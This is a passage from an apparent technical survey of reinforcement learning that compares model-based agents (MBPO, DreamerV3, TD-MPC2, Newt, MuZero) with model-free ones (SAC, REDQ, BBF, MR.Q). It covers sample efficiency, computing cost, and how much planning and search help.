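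How long should the rollouts be? In the first bound that Janner and colleagues derived for branched rollouts, the best length was zero, which means not using the model at all. That bound assumed that a model's error grows by twice the amount the policy has changed since it collected the data. When they measured the error, it grew more slowly, especially in models trained on more data. A revised bound uses the model's error under the current policy. Rearranged, it favours adding another step to a rollout of *k* steps as long as

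γᵏ × (change in policy) > model error

with both quantities measured as differences in probability. For a policy change of 0.10, a model error of 0.09 and γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is greater than 0.10, the best length is zero.

In tests on simulated robots, MBPO did as well on a four-legged "Ant" after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. A one-legged hopper took the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time to learn, and a two-legged walker 40 minutes. Janner and colleagues then varied the design on the hopper:

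| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Rollouts growing from 1 to 15 steps | Best performance |
| One-step rollouts throughout | Kept much of the benefit |
| 200-step rollouts | Worse than short rollouts |
| 500-step rollouts | Too inaccurate for effective learning |
| No model, but as many updates per real step | Only slightly faster than ordinary SAC |

MBPO also uses an ensemble of networks, each trained to predict the dynamics from a different resampling of the data, and picks one at random for every simulated step. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. If only one of five networks wrongly predicts that leaning forward is fast, a policy benefits from the mistake on about a fifth of its simulated steps, and the other four networks' predictions lower its simulated return. With both remedies, returns in the hopper model closely tracked real returns.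 Across the tasks, the models tended to underestimate real returns, whereas a policy exploiting model errors would produce overestimates. The published variations don't separate the ensemble's contribution from that of the short rollouts.

These savings in experience require more computation. MBPO makes 20 to 40 updates for each real step, where SAC normally makes one. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) puts the increase in policy updates at 2.5 to 5 times, presumably as a total over a training run that needs far fewer real steps. Generating the rollouts takes additional computation.

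### Two challenges to MBPO

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) showed that extra updates can be useful without a model, contrary to what the last row of the table seemed to show. Its method, REDQ, makes many updates per real step using only real samples, and uses an ensemble of value networks to keep its estimates from drifting upwards. REDQ matched or beat MBPO. On a simulated humanoid, a variant reached a score of 5,000 after 150,000 steps, three times MBPO's score at that point. Much of MBPO's advantage over SAC therefore came from learning more from each sample, which a better model-free method could also do.

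The other challenge concerned the choice of tasks. MBPO had become known for its results on robots from a collection called OpenAI Gym. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, confirmed that a version with one-step rollouts beat SAC on six Gym tasks. They then ran it with the same settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which has similar robots and the same physics engine. It generally did worse than SAC on these tasks, and on six of them it never improved on a random policy. Removing the simulated samples turns MBPO back into SAC, which learned all six, so the simulated samples must have caused the failures.

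Model error explains some of this. On the Gym tasks it settled well below 25% of the size of the predicted quantity. On the Control Suite's hopper tasks it exceeded 100%, which is worse than predicting zero every time. On the other failed tasks it was above 25%, but errors were not always larger than in Gym. Remedies for overestimated values and for networks that lose their ability to learn helped on some tasks but not consistently. ALM, a second method that trains its policy on simulated data, failed in the same way. But DreamerV3, another such method, learns the Control Suite tasks from few samples, so not every method of this type fails.

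Short rollouts remain standard advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on 5 to 20 simulated samples for every real one once the model is trusted enough, with the real samples kept to limit the effect of its errors.

### Learning from 100,000 Atari steps now

SimPLe's budget became a benchmark, Atari 100k. An agent gets 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, with every action repeated for four frames. Its score on each game is

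(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

so 1 means human level. Since a few games produce enormous scores, researchers report the median and the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages the middle half of the results, as well as the ordinary mean.

| Agent | Type | Mean | Median | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Model-based, searches before acting | 2.43 | 1.29 | – |
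| EASimulus | Model-based, no search | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| BBF | Model-free | 2.25 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 2026 ensemble agent | Model-free | 1.80 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The figures for EfficientZero V2 come from *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), and those for EASimulus come from *From Observations to Events* (2026), which introduced it. The two model-free rows come from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), which presents the ensemble agent.

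EfficientZero V2 (2024), a model-based agent, has the highest mean and median. Search at decision time, one use of a model that replay cannot copy, contributes to its scores. Among agents that don't search, the best model-free IQM is 0.07 higher than the best model-based one, but this gap is too small to show which approach is better, since the scores come from separate sets of experiments. Published mean scores for DreamerV3 alone range from 1.12 to the 1.25 listed in *NASDAQ* (2026).

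Model-free agents have reached this level partly by overcoming problems caused by heavy replay. If an agent keeps replaying one rewarded step, its network may also raise the estimated value of repeating the same action in the next state, which then raises the estimate for the first. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 could in the extreme produce an estimated value of 100. The ensemble agent breaks this loop by excluding the same action when it estimates the next state's value after a reward. Replaying old samples many times also lets a few weights dominate the network, so the agent resets any layer where this happens.

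BBF (Bigger, Better, Faster), a 2023 agent, also uses resets, and its network is much larger than those of earlier agents. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) found in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* that widening BBF's network to about five times as many parameters lowered its IQM from 0.84 to 0.72 and took 14 times the computation. Averaging the value estimates of five separate networks instead raised it to 0.96, with about eight times the computation. BBF's score here is lower than in the table because all three agents made two updates per real step, and BBF does best with eight.

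BBF also trains its network to predict its own internal representation of future states. It uses these predictions only as extra supervision, never to simulate samples or choose actions. Janner and colleagues link the sample efficiency of standard model-based methods to the extra supervision from predicting observations.

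## Recent benchmark comparisons that count computing time

Learning to predict gives an agent a model to plan with and also changes its features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from each observation. The model-free Atari agent BBF uses prediction only for its effect on features. If most of the advantage of model-based agents comes from better features, an agent could learn from equally few samples without the computation that planning requires. Several recent comparisons provide evidence on this question, and some of them measure hours of training as well as samples.

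### How four agents use their predictions

DreamerV3, which appeared in 2023, uses a network to compress each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers much shorter than an image. A model learns to predict the next latent state and the reward. Like MBPO, DreamerV3 simulates short rollouts from states in its memory and uses them to train a policy and a value function. It chooses actions with the policy alone, without simulating rollouts.

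Hansen, Su and Wang (2024), in *TD-MPC2*, introduced an agent that does plan when it acts, by model-predictive control. It also learns a model of latent states, but it doesn't have to reconstruct the original observation from them. To choose an action, it simulates many short sequences of actions. It scores a sequence of three as

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³Q

where each *r* is a predicted reward and Q is the stored value at the end of the sequence. TD-MPC2 then tries new sequences close to the best ones, and repeats this several times before it acts. Such short plans lean heavily on stored values. If every step pays 1 and γ is 0.99, the sequence is worth 100, and the three predicted rewards contribute less than 3 of that.

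The same researchers extended the design to Newt, a single agent for 200 tasks (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025, *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*). Newt receives a written instruction for each task, such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location". It learns from 10 to 40 demonstrations per task as well as from its own experience.

MR.Q makes nearly the same predictions as TD-MPC2 but never plans with them. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues built it to test whether the benefit comes from the learned features rather than from planning (*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). During training, MR.Q takes five consecutive steps from stored experience and encodes the first state as a list of features. It then predicts the features of each later state, the rewards and whether the episode ended, using the encoded features and the recorded actions.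 The prediction errors train the encoder. A separate policy and value function take the features as input and learn from real samples, using a version of TD3, a standard model-free method for continuous actions.

### Why predicting can help without planning

Prediction gives the encoder extra supervision at every step, even when there is no reward. Learning from values alone is harder, partly because the targets shift as the policy and value estimates change.

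Fujimoto and colleagues also adapt a 2008 theorem about values that are a linear function of fixed features. Under this theorem, model-free learning and planning with a linear model arrive at exactly the same values if they use the same data. Suppose state A gives a reward of 1 and leads to state B, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, A is worth 1.9 and B is worth 1. The agent describes each state by a single feature and estimates the state's value by multiplying that feature by a learned weight.

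If the feature is 1 for A and 2 for B, model-free learning settles on a weight of 0.94. It values A at 0.94 and B at 1.88, which puts them in the wrong order. An agent that plans by fitting a linear model to predict the next feature and the reward, then adding up the predicted rewards, gets the same two wrong values. Changing the feature to 1.9 for A and 1 for B fixes the error, because both methods then find a weight of 1 and get both values right.

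A second theorem bounds the error in the values by 1/(1−γ) times a weighted sum of the errors in predicting rewards and next features. Features that make prediction easy are therefore good for estimating values. These proofs cover evaluating a fixed policy with linear functions, but MR.Q uses a nonlinear value network. When Fujimoto and colleagues made that network linear, performance collapsed on every benchmark, so the theorems are better read as motivation for the design than as an explanation of its results.

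MR.Q ran ten times on each of 118 tasks, with the same settings throughout. The table gives average scores for simulated robots. In the Gym column, ordinary TD3 scores 1. The Control Suite scores are out of 1,000, and the agents there received either sensor readings, such as joint angles, or images.

| Agent | Gym, 1 million steps | Control Suite, sensors, 500,000 steps | Control Suite, images, 500,000 steps |
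|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 602 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 492 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.76 | 530 | 463 |
| Best other model-free agent | 1.57 (TD7) | 566 (TD7) | 510 (DrQ-v2) |

MR.Q also had fewer parameters than the two model-based agents, and it trained and acted substantially faster.

MR.Q's lead over TD-MPC2 in the sensor column comes entirely from four tasks with a simulated dog, on which MR.Q averaged 832 and TD-MPC2 averaged 416. On the other 24 tasks, TD-MPC2 was slightly ahead, 844 to 836. Controlling the dog means choosing 38 numbers at every step, according to the task list in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025). This may make it hard to find good action sequences by search.

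Fujimoto and colleagues then trained the encoder only through the value function, without prediction. The average score fell by 0.56 on Gym, by about 190 points on the Control Suite with sensors and by about 70 with images. Those losses would put MR.Q below TD-MPC2 on Gym and on the Control Suite with sensors, but leave it ahead with images. Prediction therefore accounts for much of MR.Q's performance, even though MR.Q never simulates the future to choose an action.

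### MR.Q against Newt

In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues extended this test to many tasks at once. They compared MR.Q with Newt on MMBench, the benchmark that Hansen and colleagues had built for Newt. MMBench has 200 tasks in ten domains, including walking robots, robot arms, mazes and arcade games. Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran each agent with five random seeds. Most runs lasted 10 million real steps, a tenth of the number in the Newt paper, because they wanted to see which agent learned more from limited experience.

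MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten domains, both during training and at the end. It also did better in all five domains tested with image inputs, which the same pretrained network processed for both agents. MR.Q stayed ahead when training was extended to 50 million steps.

These runs trained a separate agent for each domain, so each budget of 10 million steps covered only one domain's tasks. In the Newt paper, 100 million steps over 200 tasks came to 500,000 per task. If an agent divides its steps evenly, 10 million steps give about 204,000 to each of the 49 robot-arm tasks in the Meta-World domain and about 1.7 million to each of the six tasks in the MuJoCo domain. By this measure, six of the ten domains had more experience per task than in the Newt paper.

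The difference was smaller when one agent learned all 200 tasks together. After 2 million steps, MR.Q had a normalised score of 0.11 and Newt 0.08. MR.Q's lead then shrank to between 5% and 8%, and the two finished with similar scores.

After training agents for 10 million steps, Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested them on 28 tasks the agents had never seen. MR.Q averaged 0.13 before any practice on the new tasks and 0.62 after 200,000 steps of practice on each, while Newt averaged 0.09 and 0.55. Newt still finished ahead on 11 of the 28 tasks.

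Each training run took roughly 12 to 60 hours, usually on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Obando-Ceron and colleagues plotted scores against hours for five domains, and MR.Q reached high scores sooner in all five. It did so both because it learned more from each step and because it spent less time on each one, so the plots don't isolate the time that planning takes.

### A simpler agent that kept up with Newt

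Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude from these results that success across many tasks comes mainly from learning good features, not from model-based control. In one test, they removed MR.Q's encoder, which left TD3 working directly from sensor readings and a list of 512 numbers that encodes the instruction. MR.Q beat TD3 in three of the four domains they tried and equalled it in the other. But TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four, which complicates their conclusion.

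This is hard to explain if predictive features matter most. Newt trains its encoder to predict future latent states and rewards, much as MR.Q does, so it should have beaten an agent with no encoder. Perhaps the features helped little in these domains, or perhaps something else in Newt cancelled their benefit, such as planning with inaccurate values or using settings that don't suit the budget. MR.Q and Newt differ in several ways besides planning, so we can't tell from MR.Q's lead how much planning helped or hurt. Measuring that would require testing a single agent with and without planning.

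Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that, in the MuJoCo domain, 66 independent directions were needed to capture 95% of the variation in MR.Q's features, but only 15 for TD3's, and that more units in TD3's value network had stopped responding. These differences may help explain why MR.Q beat TD3, but an agent with these defects still kept up with Newt.

Even the comparison between MR.Q and TD3 doesn't isolate the effect of prediction, because removing the encoder also makes the network smaller. The earlier test by Fujimoto and colleagues is cleaner, since it kept the encoder and changed only how it learned. Another test added prediction to PPO, a model-free method that learns from fresh experience. On two simulated robots, PPO did better with prediction at all four network sizes, while enlarging the network without prediction helped little or not at all. In multitask learning, however,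 factors other than prediction could explain the gains. Obando-Ceron and colleagues report that *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* obtained significant gains from much larger value networks, with a different way of representing values and extra measures to keep training stable.

Newt may also not have been at its best. In the tests by Hansen and colleagues, Newt learned from fewer samples than FastTD3, a modern version of TD3, and reached a higher overall score after 100 million steps. The two papers rank Newt and TD3 in opposite orders, but they used different versions of TD3 and different budgets, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

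Newt's training schedule is suited to a long run. Hansen and colleagues found that its planner at first chose worse actions than the policy learned from demonstrations, because the value function was still inaccurate. They therefore bias the planner towards that policy and gradually remove the bias over the first 12% of training, or 12 million steps in a run of 100 million. If removing the bias still took 12 million steps, a 10-million-step run would end before the planner was fully in use. If it took 12% of the shorter run, the bias would be gone after 1.2 million steps, when the value function might still be inaccurate.

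Newt trains on demonstrations before it starts to act, and half of the data in each later update comes from them. Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't mention demonstrations when they describe their training protocol. Newt may have run without them, in which case it lacked an important part of its design. If instead it was the only agent that had them, MR.Q's lead is more impressive than it looks. The 50-million-step runs reduce some of the doubts about the schedule, but they cover only half of Newt's original budget.

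### Where model-based agents are ahead

With its full budget, Newt had a normalised score of 0.438 on the 200 tasks. Its lead over PPO and FastTD3 came partly from two Control Suite domains, the ManiSkill robot tasks, and a set of arcade games. In the MuJoCo, Box2D and Atari domains, it often did no better than an agent that only copied the demonstrations. Newt also transferred well to 20 new tasks. After 100,000 training steps on each, it averaged 0.868, compared with 0.480 for the same design trained from scratch.

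Newt could also carry out plans of up to 48 steps without observing the results along the way, although it had trained on sequences of only three. It performed almost as well this way as when it replanned after every step in most of the eight tasks Hansen and colleagues tested. MR.Q has no planner, so it cannot make such plans.

The count of 100 million steps excludes the training needed to produce the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues generated them with 200 TD-MPC2 agents, each trained for 5 million steps, for a total of one billion. People could supply demonstrations instead, but that would take up their time.

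DreamerV3's best results are in games. Fujimoto and colleagues compared MR.Q with DreamerV3's published Atari scores at 2.5 million steps, and DreamerV3 scored higher with a network 40 times as large. One of the widest gaps was 1,310 to 50 on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and an agent must explore to find them. On the Control Suite's humanoid, DreamerV3 never learned to stand and scored 5 out of 1,000, while MR.Q scored 868. Fujimoto and colleagues say that MR.Q isn't equipped for hard exploration or for tasks that require the agent to remember something missing from the current observation.

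DreamerV3's developers compared it with the model-free agent IMPALA on 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms. DreamerV3 did better after 100 million steps than IMPALA did after 1 billion. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Collecting diamonds requires a long series of steps with few rewards along the way.

A newer model-based agent has outperformed DreamerV3 on Craftax-classic, a two-dimensional survival game that requires exploration and long-term reasoning. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report that their agent earned 69.66% of the maximum reward after a million steps. DreamerV3 earned 53.2% and human players 65.0%. Dedieu and colleagues first built a strong model-free agent and then added a model, so some of their lead over DreamerV3 may come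 from the model-free part.

Newt may also fall short of what model-based agents can do on many tasks. *Mixture-of-World Models* argues that a single model has trouble capturing very different tasks, and divides the work among modules.

Few of these reports give samples, network size and training time together:

| Agent | Test | Real steps | Parameters | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
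| Newt | 200 MMBench tasks together | 100 million | 20 million | 11.2 days on one RTX 3090, or 4.6 days on two RTX 5090s | 0.438 |
| MR.Q and Newt | Same 200 tasks, early in training | 2 million | – | – | 0.11 and 0.08 |
| MR.Q and Newt | MMBench domains separately | 10 million each | – | About 12–60 hours, usually on one A100 | MR.Q equal or higher |
| Dedieu and colleagues' agent and DreamerV3 | Craftax-classic | 1 million | – | – | 69.7% and 53.2% |

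The two RTX models are consumer graphics cards. Newt's training time fell by more than half on newer and more numerous cards, with the same algorithm and number of steps. Training times from different papers are therefore comparable only if the hardware matches.

### The price of a step and the price of an hour

An agent that needs fewer real steps and fewer hours is the better choice whatever each of them costs. According to Obando-Ceron and colleagues, this was MR.Q's position against Newt in five domains at 10 million steps. Prices matter when one agent needs fewer steps and the other needs less computing. If an agent takes N steps at a price of *p* each, and T hours of computing at a price of *c* each, its training costs

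Np + Tc

Suppose a planning agent needs 100,000 steps and 40 hours to learn a task, while a model-free agent needs 200,000 steps and 10 hours. An hour of computing costs $2. The planning agent saves 100,000 steps but spends an extra $60 on computing, so it is cheaper overall if each real step costs more than $0.0006.

On a robot that takes ten steps a second and costs $50 an hour to run, each step costs about $0.0014. Training costs about $219 for the planner and $298 for the model-free agent. The ranking reverses in a simulator that runs a thousand steps a second on a computer costing $2 an hour. The steps there cost almost nothing, and training the same agents costs about $80 for the planner and $20 for the model-free agent.

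Most published comparisons use simulators, where steps are quick to run, but treat them as scarce. That makes sense if the aim is to find methods for physical machines. A robot acting 20 times a second would need 58 days of continuous operation to take Newt's 100 million steps, about five times as long as Newt's training took on a single RTX 3090. A method that halved the number of steps would be worth using on such a robot even if it doubled the computation.

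The size of the budget can also reverse a ranking, because one agent may improve quickly and then level off while another starts slowly and keeps improving. On the 200 tasks combined, MR.Q's lead was 37% after 2 million steps but almost zero by the end of training. A budget in hours favours agents that take more steps per hour, so an agent that learns more from each step can still lose because it has taken fewer steps.

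Training time also leaves out the computing needed to use the agent after training. If planning takes 20 milliseconds per action and running a policy takes 1 millisecond, a billion decisions take about 5,600 hours of computing with the planner and 280 hours with the policy. TD-MPC2 and Newt need this extra computing whenever they choose actions by planning.

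## Experiments that vary how much an agent plans

Researchers can isolate the effect of planning by keeping the same agent and changing only how far ahead it looks, how many futures it simulates, or whether it plans during training, when acting, or both. The comparison between MR.Q and Newt could not isolate this effect. Varying how much an agent plans also lets researchers compare the benefit of planning with the computation it uses, which is easy to count.

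### The cost of looking ahead

If an agent has b actions at every step and tries every sequence of d actions, its tree of possible futures has bᵈ leaves. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. Looking six moves ahead means 729 million. If each action had five possible random outcomes, the four-step tree would have 150⁴ leaves, or about 506 million.

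Many environments have too many chance outcomes to list. The sparse sampling that Hester and Stone describe instead draws a fixed number of next states, C, for each action. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) introduced the method in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* and proved that C does not have to grow with the number of states. This is because the planner uses the sampled states only to estimate an average value, which is also why an agent can plan with a rough model. A decision therefore takes the same amount of computation whether the environment has a thousand states or infinitely many.

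The running time grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, values can reach 10. For a policy whose value is within 1 of the best possible, the theorem prescribes a tree 79 steps deep with about 55 billion samples for each action at every node, or roughly 10⁸⁷² leaves. Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which here would still be about 10⁴³⁶.

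Kearns and colleagues prove that any planner that can only draw samples from a model will, in some environments, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. Their example is a tree in which each state offers two actions and a single leaf, picked at random, gives a reward. With 30 steps there are about a billion leaves, and nothing along the way indicates which one has the reward, so the planner has to try about half of them, on average, to find it.

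Planners can do better when different actions lead to overlapping sets of states. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) uses this overlap by drawing one set of states for each future step and evaluating every candidate action against that set, weighting each state to reflect how likely the action is to lead there. With 1,000 states per step and ten candidate actions in each state, the planner computes ten million terms per step, or about 200 million for 20 steps. A tree with ten actions per state would have 10²⁰ leaves at that depth, even if each action had only one possible outcome.

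Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that, under certain conditions, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the horizon. One condition is that the shared states are reasonably likely under the actions the planner is evaluating. The tree with one hidden reward does not meet this condition, because only one path leads to each of its states. In simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat planners that build trees, often in less time. The version they tested needs transition probabilities, or an approximation to them, as well as sampled next states.

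### Searching the promising branches first

From the 1950s, game programs relied on minimax, which tries every move and looks ahead as far as it can, in case a move that looks harmless allows an attack. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts that in 2006 Monte Carlo tree search played Go much better than minimax did, even though it samples moves and deliberately leaves some out.

Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts at the current state and follows the tree downwards, choosing an action at every node, until it reaches a state that is not yet in the tree. The program estimates that state's value, for example by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then adds the state to the tree and updates the average result of every action along the path.

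The rule for choosing actions determines where the effort goes. In the standard version, UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, each simulation takes the action with the highest

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the search has tried that action there. This is the basic form, for results between 0 and 1. Suppose that after 100 visits, one action averages 0.6 over 80 tries and another averages 0.5 over 20. Their bonuses are 0.34 and 0.68, so the totals are 0.94 and 1.18, and the next simulation tries the second action. If it keeps doing worse, its bonus shrinks and the search returns to the first. The bonus works like the optimism of an exploring agent, except that a bad try costs only computation.

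Savings at each node multiply, so a search that can ignore half the actions at every step reduces a 20-step tree by a factor of about a million. On randomly generated game trees with b actions per step and d steps, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations UCT needed to find the right move grew roughly as b^(d/2) instead of bᵈ. For two actions and 20 steps, those formulas give about a thousand instead of a million. The work done by the classical alpha-beta method, which skips branches that cannot affect the result, grew at a similar rate. But UCT can stop at any time and still give a useful answer, and its chance of choosing the wrong move falls towards zero as the simulations continue.

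AlphaZero made the search more selective by using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate the value of each new position. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero won a chess match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

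Tree search is harder to use when actions are continuous, such as the forces applied by a robot's motors. Planners such as TD-MPC2 sample sequences of actions and score them, which avoids building a tree but can take many model predictions. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) tested planners for simulated control tasks. At their released settings, these planners score 9,000 sequences to make a single plan, which would take 45,000 predictions if each sequence had five steps.

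### Using stored values to stop early

The tree that Kearns and colleagues analysed gives no value to anything after its last step, so it has to be deep. They point out that a planner with an estimated value function can use it at the leaves. A deeper tree discounts any error in those values more heavily, but each extra step adds to the model error.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) analyse this trade-off in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*. Let H be the number of steps simulated, εᵥ the largest error in the stored values, and εₘ the model error at each step, measured as a difference in probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R and values between 0 and V, their proof implies that the score of a sequence of actions can be wrong by at most

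γᴴεᵥ + εₘ (R Σ tγᵗ + γᴴHV)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The first term shrinks with depth and the second grows.

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and V = 10 in this formula, simulating one more step lowers the bound as long as the value error is more than 90 times the model error on that step. If the value error is 3 and the model error is always 1%, each extra step lowers the bound, from 3 towards 0.9. If the model error instead starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each step, because the predicted states look less and less like the training data, the fourth step raises the bound, so the best depth is three. If the model error is 4% from the start, the bound is lowest with no planning.

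Looking ahead helped Sikchi and colleagues' agent most when data were scarce, which is when they expect errors in its value estimates to outweigh errors in its model. The agent plans only to choose actions. It learns its values with ordinary model-free updates, so it does not need to run a new search for each update.

A short planning horizon can be better even with unlimited computation. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) estimated models of 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. They planned with various discount factors γ but always evaluated the resulting policies at γ = 0.99. With little data, planning with a lower γ (a shorter horizon) gave better results, and the best γ tended to rise as the data increased from 5 short trajectories to 50.

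Their explanation is overfitting. At γ = 0, the agent takes the largest immediate reward, so errors in its estimated transitions cannot affect its choice. With γ close to 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be optimal, depending on the transitions, so there are many more ways for errors to make a bad policy look best.

### Training a policy to copy the search

An agent that searches before every move discards most of what it computes, but AlphaZero keeps some of it by training its network to reproduce its search results, which is known as distillation. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a search of 100 simulations then tries them 20, 70 and 10 times. AlphaZero trains the network towards 20%, 70% and 10%. The network will then favour the second move in similar positions before any search begins, so the next search can use more of its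 simulations to explore what follows that move. AlphaZero also plays games against itself and uses the results to train the network to predict who will win.

AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman strength by repeating this loop, without using human games. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, search improves the training targets, and training improves later searches. Distillation also produces a policy that can choose a move without searching, using a small fraction of the computation.

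AlphaZero needs the exact rules of the game. Its successor MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model instead. Like TD-MPC2, it plans with latent states and doesn't have to reconstruct observations. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and action probabilities, so the model can leave out details that affect none of these, such as the traffic in the heating controller's camera image.

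### Removing parts of MuZero's planning

MuZero uses search in three ways: to compute training targets, to choose actions during training and to choose actions after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these uses separately in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small maze game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board and three simulated control tasks. The full agent ran 150 simulations per move in Go, 25 in Sokoban, 10 in Minipacman and 50 in the other five tasks. Each simulation adds one state to the search tree, so a typical decision took about 50 model calls.

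The table gives median scores, on a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Where MuZero searched | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100% |

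Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Using search to produce better training targets helped most in Sokoban, Go and one of the control tasks. In the other five tasks, using search to choose actions mattered more, probably because better actions took the agent to more informative states. Dropping the search after training removed nearly all the decision-time computation and lowered the median score by only about ten points, but searching after training mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, a control task with rare rewards.

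The searches also didn't have to be deep. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training learned reasonably good policies even in Sokoban and Go, and deeper search made results worse in Minipacman. More simulations per move generally helped training, but too many harmed it in several tasks. In Ms. Pacman, two simulations were enough to learn well.

Extra search after training often didn't help. When Hamrick and colleagues raised the number of simulations to 625 in the seven tasks other than Go, scores were a median of 4.7 points below the standard agent's. Compounding model error may be part of the reason, but replacing the learned model with the real simulator improved on the standard agent by only about two points. With the simulator, the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the search could then use information that a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts would stop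 being edible.

Errors in the value function were also a problem. Hamrick and colleagues replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the policy. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once and choose the one with the highest estimated value. Breadth-first search did much worse than using the policy without any search, even with a perfect simulator. The value network was probably trained on few examples of actions that the policy rarely takes, so it estimated their values poorly. Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids such actions because the policy guides it.

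Search helped little in unfamiliar mazes. In Minipacman, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes scored slightly higher in new mazes when they used up to 125 simulations, but their scores dropped sharply with more. Searching with the real simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still scored far below one trained directly on the new mazes.

These experiments measured performance after long training, so they do not show how much planning reduces the number of samples an agent needs, although Hamrick and colleagues report similar results with a measure based on regret. Even the weakest version used its model for one step, so 46.7% is not the score of a fully model-free agent. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular tasks, perhaps even Sokoban, require less sophisticated reasoning than researchers assume.

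### Trading training for search in Hex

Search and training can both improve play, and Jones (2021) compared how much compute each takes to reach a given level of strength in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The experiments used Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved copies at different stages of training, and played them against one another. On the largest board, Jones also varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes per move.

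Each tenfold increase in training computation let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the decision-time computation. If the computation per node stayed the same, an agent with 100 times the training computation could therefore evaluate one node per move instead of searching 225 and play equally well. More training could not reduce the number of nodes further, because an agent has to evaluate at least one.

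Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that training could substitute for it so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise. Each search therefore takes little compute, but the agent has to search again at the next move.

The better choice therefore depends on how many decisions the agent will make. Suppose one agent takes T operations to train, and another takes 10T but needs only a fifteenth as much computation per move. The second uses less computation overall once the first has spent about 9.6T on its moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4.12 million arithmetic operations per node for one of the networks, so a search of 64 nodes takes about 264 million. If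 the first agent used that search and took 10¹⁵ operations to train, the second would use less computation overall after about 37 million moves, or roughly a million games.

Search has an advantage in Hex because the rules supply a perfect model. With a learned model, extra simulations also add model error, so they may replace less training than the same number would in Hex.

### Chess without search

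Chess is a demanding test of whether a policy can replace search. Almost every game soon reaches positions that nobody has played, so a program can't rely on memorized moves. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, with 50 milliseconds per move. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict these estimates. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, evaluates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest, without simulating any replies.

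The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level there. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap: people resign in lost positions while programs play on, programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable because they rarely play each other.

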